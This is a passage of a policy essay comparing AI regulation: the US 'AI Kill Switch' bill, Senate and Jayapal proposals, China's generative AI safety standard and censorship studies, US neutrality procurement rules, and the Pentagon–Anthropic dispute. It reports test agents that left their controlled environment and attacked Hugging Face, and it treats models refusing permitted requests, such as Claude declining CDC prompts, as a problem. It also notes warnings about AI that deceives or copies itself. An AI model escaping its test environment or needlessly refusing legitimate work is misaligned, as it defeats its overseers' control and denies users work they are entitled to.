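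The bill may also miss the breach that prompted it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal OpenAI evaluation, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing. A court might hold that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment. But OpenAI had not released the model used in the evaluation, so it was not offering the model to anyone and had earned nothing from it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also doubts that the model had gone astray. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he describes a system that did what its developer told it to do. On that view, the model pursued an intended goal but chose an unintended target.

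The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on audits and incident reporting, would close part of this gap. It would let the commerce secretary suspend even a developer's internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

On 26 November Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected him chair of their caucus, and he wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If the bill does not pass by then, it will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it.

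### Three developers under the Act's financial tests

The bill sets its first test in dollars, whereas most AI laws count operations. Suppose a cloud company charges $2.50 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then $100 million buys 40 million hours:

(4 × 10⁷) × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is between the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the Californian one of 10²⁶. If the price of computing halves, the same money buys twice as many operations, so the test becomes more lenient as chips improve. At the assumed price, the largest Chinese training runs, which ChinaTalk puts at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would cost only about $35 million. Some of the strongest open models could therefore be exempt whatever their revenue, unless officials also counted experiments before the final training run.

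In a hypothetical case, the Act is in force in 2027 with the bill's definitions, and three American developers have each spent more than $100 million on computing power for a model.

| Developer | Computing cost of its model | Revenue from its models in 2026 | Does the Act apply in 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large incumbent that sells hosted access | $400 million | $30 billion | Yes, but perhaps not to its newest model |
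| Well-funded entrant that opens its API in February 2027 | $300 million | None | No |
| Open-weight developer that gives its model away | $150 million | None | No |

The incumbent clearly has to comply for the models it sold in 2026, but it might not have to comply for a stronger model released in March 2027. The bill counts revenue "from such technology", and the new model would have earned nothing in 2026. If officials treat each model as a separate technology, the bill won't cover the company's most capable product until 2028. They could avoid this by treating all of the company's models as one technology.

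The fines would also be a smaller burden for the incumbent. It has revenue of about $82 million a day, so the maximum penalty for defying an emergency order, $20 million a day, would take less than a quarter of it. A company that had only just reached the $500 million line would have revenue of about $1.4 million a day and could not keep defying an order for long. But the bill also lets the attorney general ask a court to enforce an order, which would matter more to the incumbent than the fine.

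The imaginary entrant escapes the Act at first because it is new. Similar companies exist. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. Even if the entrant earns $2 billion from its API in 2027, the Act will not apply to it until 1 January 2028, however dangerous its model is.

The open-weight developer has no revenue, so it doesn't meet the second test. If it allows only personal, academic or other non-commercial use of the model, it also qualifies for an exemption. A cloud company that hosts the same weights and earns $500 million from them might have to comply instead, but it could switch off only its own copy.

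The bill does let officials narrow these gaps. The secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and models within 90 days and then every year, and consider how developers make their weights available. A new definition could cover the entrant, but it could not give anyone the power to shut down a model that people have already downloaded. Lieu seems to have a different danger in mind. His office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quotes him as blaming advanced closed-weight models for the recent hacks.

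### The Senate's power to block a release

Senate majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, tried to write a law that would apply before the public gets a model. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported in September that they were discussing a "duty of care", which would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block a model it judged unsafe, and to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks.

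The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It was unclear which steps would count as reasonable. In ordinary negligence law, courts define "reasonable" over many cases, but a developer needs to know what it means before releasing a model. The senators had also not settled who would run the safety tests, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, identifies as the main dispute.

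Developers could challenge a block in federal court, but negotiators were still discussing whether the government would have to persuade a judge before blocking a release or the developer would have to sue afterwards. Requiring the government to go to court first would protect developers better, because officials would need their evidence ready. If the developer had to sue, it would lose sales during the case and might accept even a poorly justified order, because a competitor would have launched something better by the time it won.

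The negotiators never published a text. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections. By late November he hoped for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

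*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control Congress from January, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. This makes a licensing law more likely to reach a vote, but Democrats cannot enact one alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump has also suggested that he would refuse to sign new rules for AI, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. For an override, supporters would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House.

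### A charter for every AI company

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposed a much broader system on 1 October. Her framework would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States, much as a national bank does (Office of Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026).

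Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that under Jayapal's bill, Congress would have to approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, while a new National AI Charter Authority would approve those for smaller companies. Companies would need new approval every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, after tests in isolated government facilities. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown, and executives would certify each quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their company was complying. The harshest sanction would be the loss of the charter, which Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* compares to a corporate death penalty.

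Broadband Breakfast's account mentions no appeals procedure. Congress could create one for the new authority's decisions, as it has for other agencies. An appeal would be harder to design for a large company, because a court cannot order Congress to approve a charter. The company would have to lobby for a vote, and a few legislators might be able to delay it for reasons unrelated to safety. The $1 billion threshold would send many of these decisions to Congress, because investors often value AI companies above that before they have much revenue.

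As of 28 November, the proposal was still an outline, and no bill was before the House. It did not define "AI company", so it was unclear whether a bank that trains its own fraud detector would need a charter.

Jayapal's proposal takes more account of the market's structure than any other so far. She thinks safety rules alone leave a few companies in control, so she would let chartered companies own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and would bar them from search and social media. Google would have to separate its cloud computing, search and model-training businesses. Amazon, headquartered in Jayapal's district, also rents out computing power and develops its own models.

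### Few firms to supervise

Concentration in the AI industry makes supervision easier in one respect. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names five firms that a House draft covering frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue would reach: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A regulator with a few hundred staff could know each of them well, which would be impossible in an industry with thousands of small producers.

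But it is hard to punish a firm when there are only five, because hospitals, banks and software companies build on these firms' models. A shutdown harms customers who have done nothing wrong, as the Fable 5 order did. The Kill Switch Act would therefore have officials consider the disruption to critical infrastructure and whether services could move to a backup. A regulator may still tolerate a violation by a large firm when it would revoke a small firm's licence for the same violation.

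In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to Anderljung and colleagues, Jeremy Howard argues that licensing would further concentrate power in the leading AI companies. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm with it. A regulator who insists on safety, he says, will therefore let the public use models only through restricted services. The companies behind those services would keep the full model, which they could study, modify and use to build its successor, so their lead would grow. A newcomer who wanted to match them would first need permission from a licensing board that those companies have every reason to influence.

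Defenders of licensing usually reply that thresholds spare small firms. Anderljung and colleagues would license only the riskiest activities, and a supporter quoted by the Office of Ted Lieu stresses that the Kill Switch Act applies to the largest developers. This addresses concerns about students and small start-ups, but Howard's main concern is the newcomer who tries to build a model as good as the best. A threshold based on computing power or capability would cover that company just as it becomes a serious competitor, possibly before it has sold anything. A revenue threshold would apply only after the company has succeeded, which addresses Howard's concern much better but exempts the entrant in the table above, whose model may be as dangerous as the incumbent's. No choice of threshold avoids this conflict, because a new company's first frontier model adds the competition Howard wants to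 protect while posing the risk that licensing is meant to control.

Howard would regulate how people use models and access to sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, but not model development. He argues that a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face weakens this argument because OpenAI was still testing the model internally, so rules for commercial applications would not have applied.

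### What a licence costs

The cost to a newcomer depends on what the licence requires. Keeping the ability to shut a model down should add little for a company that serves the model from machines it controls, at least compared with $100 million of computing power. Jayapal's conditions would cost far more because they would apply to a company's ownership, board and sources of data.

Banking, her model, provides some evidence on new entrants. Americans founded more than 100 banks a year on average between 1990 and 2008, but only seven in total between 2009 and 2013, after the financial crisis and a tightening of the rules. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that at least three quarters of the fall would have happened without the tighter rules, because interest rates were low and the economy was weak. A charter requirement can therefore coexist with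 many new firms, although stricter conditions may have discouraged some. AI entrants must already spend so much on chips and staff that a moderate licence fee would probably deter few of them.

Delay may matter more than fees. During a 30-day review of a new model, a company with $500 million in annual revenue can keep selling its old one and take in about $41 million. An entrant with no other product earns nothing in that time and still has to pay its staff.

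### Influence and waiting

Because regulators depend on the companies' expertise, the companies may also influence the rules. In 2023 the Senate held nine closed "AI Insight Forums". *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticises them for giving technology executives extraordinary access to senators. Howard notes that many of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* had links to OpenAI and Google. These links are a reason for suspicion, but they do not show that the companies designed licensing to suit themselves. The Senate forums led to a report that emphasised new funding and contained little about safeguards. If the industry captured that process, it used its influence to avoid regulation, not to obtain a licensing system that would protect incumbents.

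Companies could exert influence more easily once a licensing body existed. Its staff would meet the same few companies every week and might hope to work for them later. Thierer describes a subtler effect, in which companies do only what the government requires and stop competing on safety. He calls the result a "false baseline of safety". The danger is greatest where a regulator copies the tests that companies already run, because passing them would provide no new evidence of safety. Government laboratories that design their own tests would reduce this danger, but they would have to pay enough to recruit people from the companies they inspect.

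Review also shifts business between competitors, and the leader in this market changes quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking where users vote between anonymous answers, GPT-4 stayed first for most of a year until Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. That November, first place changed hands between Google and OpenAI three times in about a week. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to GPT-5.6 in June, Anthropic and OpenAI made four launches, about 27 days apart on average, so a rival may launch while a company waits 30 days for approval.

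If every frontier developer waits equally long for a licence, none gains much on the others. Unequal waits distort competition, and in June customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to GPT-5.5 the same evening. A fixed deadline for decisions would limit the advantage that officials could give one American company over another, but it would not protect American companies from foreign rivals that publish their weights without waiting for a licence.

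## China's standard for what models may say

Anyone who offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must keep its answers within limits the state sets. A technical standard specifies how many test questions to ask and how many answers may break the rules. The American senators who discussed a duty of care were far less specific and never settled what a developer would have to do to meet it.

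### The Interim Measures and registration

The basic rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt.

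Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", twelve values adopted by the Communist Party in 2012, including prosperity, harmony and patriotism. These are too general to test answers against, so the article also names prohibited content, such as incitement to overturn the socialist system, separatism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and anything that harms the nation's image. An earlier version, the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, would have required generated content to "reflect" the values. The final wording is easier to meet because neutral content, such as a recipe, can comply without expressing them.

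The provider is legally responsible for its model's output as the producer of that content. If the provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the model (for example, by retraining), and report to the authorities. For serious violations, officials can suspend the service.

Before launch, a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The Measures call this a filing, but Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) describes it as government approval before release. The number of filed services rose from 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), to 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of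 China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which only call a filed model through an API or similar connection, had been registered separately with local offices. Each application must display the name and number of the model it uses.

### From 31 risks to a pass mark

The assessment follows a technical document. The first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, came from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, builds on it and took effect as national standard GB/T 45654-2025 on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, not compulsory, but officials use it for filing and testing, so a company that wants to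 launch a service has good reason to follow it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of socialist core values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information
- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, gender, age or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets
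- seven violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy or reputation
- two failures that matter in sensitive services such as medical advice: gross inaccuracy, and answers too unreliable to help

Checks begin with the training data. The provider samples each source, such as a website, before and after collecting from it. It must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content in any of the first four groups. The provider then filters the remaining data and samples the result.

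To test the finished model, the provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. It also writes a bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must answer. It updates all three banks every month.

The standard requires a model to answer some questions because a model that refused everything would rarely produce prohibited content. These questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a provider cannot just make its model avoid the subject of China.

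| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
| Answers to the risk questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 |
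| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 |

People and software each check the model's answers to the risk questions, and the model must score at least 90% in both checks. Of the pass marks in the table, only this one appears in the standard's main text. The others are in an appendix labelled "for reference".

### What a pass leaves unknown

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot on the smallest permitted samples. The number of unacceptable answers it may give to the risk questions is

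1,000 × (1 − 0.90) = 100

The standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk, so a chatbot could give a prohibited answer to every question about separatism and still pass. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the bank concern separatism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them, and the chatbot is allowed to fail 100 questions in total. The refusal test might not catch the problem either. If 20 of the 500 questions in its bank concern separatism, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of them, and the chatbot is allowed to fail 15.

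The company can estimate how the chatbot would do on the rest of the bank. If exactly 900 of the 1,000 answers were acceptable, the 95% range for all 2,000 questions is about

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) × √(1,000 ÷ 1,999) ≈ 0.90 ± 0.013

or 88.7% to 91.3%. But this range says nothing reliable about questions outside the bank, because users do not draw their questions from it at random. Most of them ask about homework or dinner, so the model will probably fail much less often in ordinary use. Someone who hides a request inside a story, or builds up to it over twenty messages, may succeed much more often. The standard also encourages providers to train the model on test questions about the risks and then retest it, with no rule that the final test must use different ones. A high score may then show only that the model has learned the bank.

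### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They chose subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

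About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu count such fabrications as a sign of censorship, though a weak model may also produce a false biography of someone who rarely appears in its training data.

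The study offers some evidence that regulation is responsible for the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, and the version of ChatGLM tested, which refused least among the Chinese models, predated the Interim Measures. But ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish causation. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the models of 2026.

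*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what triggers refusals by giving ten models requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. General caution cannot explain the difference, because the activity was the same. Whether a request would help people organise also mattered more than whether it criticised the government. The models refused requests to mobilise people more often, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government.

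None of the 31 risks obviously covers a peaceful rally in the government's favour. Developers may be guessing what officials would dislike and refusing more than they need to, which makes sense when a company is much more likely to be punished for answering too much than too little. Liu and colleagues also found refusals of mild criticism that involved no organising.

#### Differences between languages

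All the models Pan and Xu tested refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Liu and colleagues found that in Chinese, models shifted from openly refusing towards deflecting, or replying without addressing the request. Counting only refusals would therefore make a model look more forthcoming in Chinese than it is.

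Counting refusals can also exaggerate censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which compares how models answer questions about political figures, notes that some apparent refusals are statements that the model has no information about the person. A model may also refuse because it detects propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will assist information operations, therefore includes 50 well-documented claims that are critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Ten of the 19 models tested complied with requests involving these claims almost as often as with harmless requests. The researchers attribute part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models to political censorship.

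#### Hosted and downloaded versions

A hosted service can block an answer with a filter outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 through the company's API in early 2025, using 646 politically sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese. Some requests returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" and no answer. Someone who downloads the weights does not get that filter.

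But the weights carry restrictions too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, cites research showing that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to models distilled from R1. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature in both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 and associates it with alignment to the Chinese government. Liu and colleagues found the difference between Chinese and foreign settings in open-weight models as well.

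The standard gives developers a reason to build the restrictions into the model itself. It applies the 90% pass mark to model-generated content, which it defines as what the model produces before any further processing. A company that put an excellent filter on an unrestricted model would fail. Chinese limits on speech therefore affect users abroad who download a model, even though the Interim Measures do not apply to them.

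Developers still have room to choose. *R1dacted* (2025) tested 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1 on DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company. V3 answered 12.9% of them with a stock response favourable to China and refused 0.5%. The researchers had selected the prompts for their effect on R1, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but it suggests that two models from one company can behave quite differently under the same rules.

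Models would still have some slant without any standard. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in a public training dataset. Versions of Claude and GPT reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. Their American developers had no duty to uphold socialist values but apparently trained on some of the same text.

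### Administration and alignment

China has shown that a state can administer a standard for model behaviour. The tests have fixed sample sizes and pass marks, and providers handle most of the testing. Under TC260-003, a company could assess itself or hire an outside assessor. Three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign an in-house assessment, although one person could fill two of the roles. Officials also check services after launch. Pan and Xu cite audits by the cyberspace regulator and a 2025 campaign in which companies improved the software they use to block politically sensitive material.

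In a note to its translation of the standard, the American research centre CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

The critics' objection that such terms are poorly defined also applies here. "Harming the national image" could cover jokes about air pollution or only fabricated reports of atrocities. The standard requires each provider to write its own criteria for recognising the 31 risks, so two companies could judge the same answer differently. The state can enforce a vague rule because companies have to interpret it, and they can protect themselves by making their models refuse more than necessary.

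The standard tests one part of alignment, whether a model keeps to limits on what it says in answer to prepared questions. It also requires providers to make answers more accurate and more responsive to the user's intent, but it sets no general pass mark for either, and an assessor only checks that the technical documents describe suitable measures. The answer about Liu Xiaobo would count as false information, but a model could give many answers like it and still pass.

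The standard also does not test whether a model pursues its assigned aim over a long task. An AI agent that deleted a company's backups when asked to tidy its files would have said nothing prohibited. TC260-003 did warn providers about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the warning. Even passing the standard does not show that a model will keep to the limits on speech when users try to bypass them, since Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models were not the hardest to bypass.

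China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, deal with behaviour over a whole conversation. The regulator's December 2025 draft would have forbidden companions designed to replace human contact or make users dependent. It would also have required providers to recognise extreme distress and to have a person take over if a user said they intended to kill themselves. These requirements are closer to duties of care than to a list of banned statements, but a provider would need tests lasting hours or weeks to show that it meets them. One human-like service was among the 133 services that completed filing in September and October.

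### The official rationale and the censorship objection

The stated purpose of the Interim Measures is to promote the healthy development of generative AI while protecting national security, the public interest and people's rights. Article 3 gives equal weight to development and security and calls for "tolerant and cautious" regulation. The exemption for research is consistent with that approach. The government regards a chatbot that speaks to millions of people as a publisher, which should follow the rules that already apply to other publishers in China. Much of the list would also be uncontroversial in other countries, since few people want a chatbot to promote terrorism, leak medical records or reject job applicants because of their age.

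The objection is that the same list protects the government from its own citizens. Officials have a stake in model output about subversion, national unity and the country's image, and they decide what counts as a violation. Pan and Xu define censorship as content restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out, and the Measures fit that definition. Refusing to identify a Nobel laureate protects nobody's safety or privacy, so the government cannot justify it on the grounds that every state forbids some speech.

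Users also cannot tell what the law has kept out of an answer. The Chinese standard requires services to describe their general limitations, but not to tell a user when the law is the reason for a refusal. Someone in Chengdu who gets an evasive answer about the 1989 protests may conclude that the model has no information about them, or that there is little to know. Kazeev and Phan propose that the assistant disclose when the law has affected its answer.

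## US procurement rules on neutrality and lawful use

The US government also sets requirements for the political content of language models, but only as a customer, so a company that sells nothing to federal agencies can ignore them. President Trump set the first in July 2025, in an order on ideological neutrality. In 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use AI models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the department tried to cut the company off from every business that works with the military.

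### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agency heads to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

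One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Google's Gemini did this in February 2024, and Google suspended the feature. That complaint was about a real inaccuracy, but DEI is the only ideology the order names, and its definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model may explain unconscious bias to a user who asks about it. An official who objected to a model raising the idea unprompted in hiring advice could cite that definition, but one who objected to an unprompted conservative idea could cite only the general ban on dogmas.

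The rule bars developers only from "intentionally" encoding judgments, so an unintended slant that a model learned from its training text does not break it. The requirement to be a neutral tool might still cover such a slant.

### Disclosure and breach

Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, set out the details in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to put both principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It also does not require agencies to apply the principles to models they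 obtain under a free open-source licence.

Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guides for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They can ask for more when the planned use calls for it, for example when the public will use the model. The additional items include the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), the types of output that filters block, the results of bias tests, any training outside the United States, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. If an agency asked, a developer would have to disclose that it had tuned its model to pass China's tests or adjusted it to comply with European privacy law.

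Unlike the Chinese standard, Vought's memo sets no passing score and leaves bias testing to vendors. The order lets vendors meet its requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A model with a strong slant could therefore satisfy that part of the neutrality principle if its vendor disclosed the slant.

A vendor is most likely to be penalized for refusing to correct a violation. For example, an official might report that a chatbot on a labour department website praises one party's wage policy. If the agency agrees that this violates the contract, it asks the vendor to correct it within a reasonable time. If the vendor refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default and charge the vendor for removing the model. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1, so the removal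 charge could exceed what a vendor had earned from the contract.

Vought also tells agencies to describe the requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". This wording supports termination and could also expose a vendor to triple damages under the False Claims Act, which applies to contractors who knowingly misstate their compliance with a material requirement. In a May acquisition letter, the Department of Energy (2026) said agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models.

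### Whether neutrality can be measured

A 2025 study shows the kind of evidence an agency might receive if it asked for proof of a model's neutrality. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and collected about 180,000 judgments of the answers from 10,007 Americans. The raters, including Democrats, saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence and raters considered them less slanted.

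*Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, tests models on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. For example, one request asks for an argument for the Democratic position on health care and the other for the Republican one. A version of Claude grades whether the two answers are equally thorough, engaged and well supported. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides evenly in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Claude's high score is not surprising, since Anthropic wrote the test and trains its models to be even-handed, but two competitors' models scored higher.

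Google's models score better than OpenAI's on both tests. The first test shows a slant almost everywhere, while the second shows that most leading models are nearly even-handed. Some of the difference may be real improvement, because Anthropic tested newer models. The rest comes from what each test measures. If public opinion moved to the right, raters would see more left-wing slant in the same answers. Comparing pairs of answers avoids that problem, but two answers can be equally thorough and both be wrong.

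#### One question under two definitions

Suppose one official asks a model for a short argument that unauthorised immigrants commit more crime than people born in the United States, and another asks for the opposite argument. The model writes both, but only to the first does it add a note that a 2020 study of Texas arrest records found US-born citizens more than twice as likely as unauthorised immigrants to be arrested for violent crimes.

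The model's note undermines only one of the arguments, so the model isn't neutral if neutrality means treating both sides alike. It is neutral if neutrality means following the evidence whichever side it helps, because the note is accurate and the first official might be misled without it. Removing the note would satisfy the first definition but not the second. Adding a matching note to the second argument would also satisfy the first definition, but the model would need contrary evidence of similar quality.

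The order could support either verdict. Its truth-seeking principle favours keeping the note, but its ban on manipulating answers could be a reason to remove it. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty doesn't settle the matter, because officials may disagree about whether records from one state are enough evidence. Paired requests work better on questions of value, such as whether the death penalty is just, because no study can show that one side is right. An agency could use them to check whether a model writes well for one party and badly for the other. For factual questions, the agency would first have to decide what the evidence shows, and people would argue about that decision.

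### The dispute over military use of Claude

The Department of War's conflict with Anthropic was about what officials could do with a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how it developed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", broadly the use of weapons that attack without a human decision. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see what the department asked the model,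 and could not alter the model or shut it down after delivery.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the department would declare the company a supply chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Treating Claude as too dangerous to use is hard to reconcile with compelling Anthropic to supply it.

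Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March, he signed formal designations under two statutes. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

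In March, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole government, proposed a draft clause that made the same demand. It would let agencies use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and forbid the system to refuse work because of the vendor's discretionary policies. It also repeated the neutrality principle. The clause would have dealt with an incident in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic and its partners fixed that problem without a new clause. A ban on discretionary refusals could also prohibit safeguards that other officials want, such as the ones whose bypass led to the export order on Fable 5 three months after the proposal.

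### Who should set the limits

The department mainly argues that elected officials and the law decide what the military may do, and that a company that forbids a lawful use puts its judgment above theirs. Joel Thayer makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

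Officials also worried about reliability. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in a December meeting that the department could phone for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits, which would be impractical during a missile attack. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions go beyond the two limits in the court record.

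Anthropic argued that it knew how its models fail. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that existing law was not written for surveillance that uses AI. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

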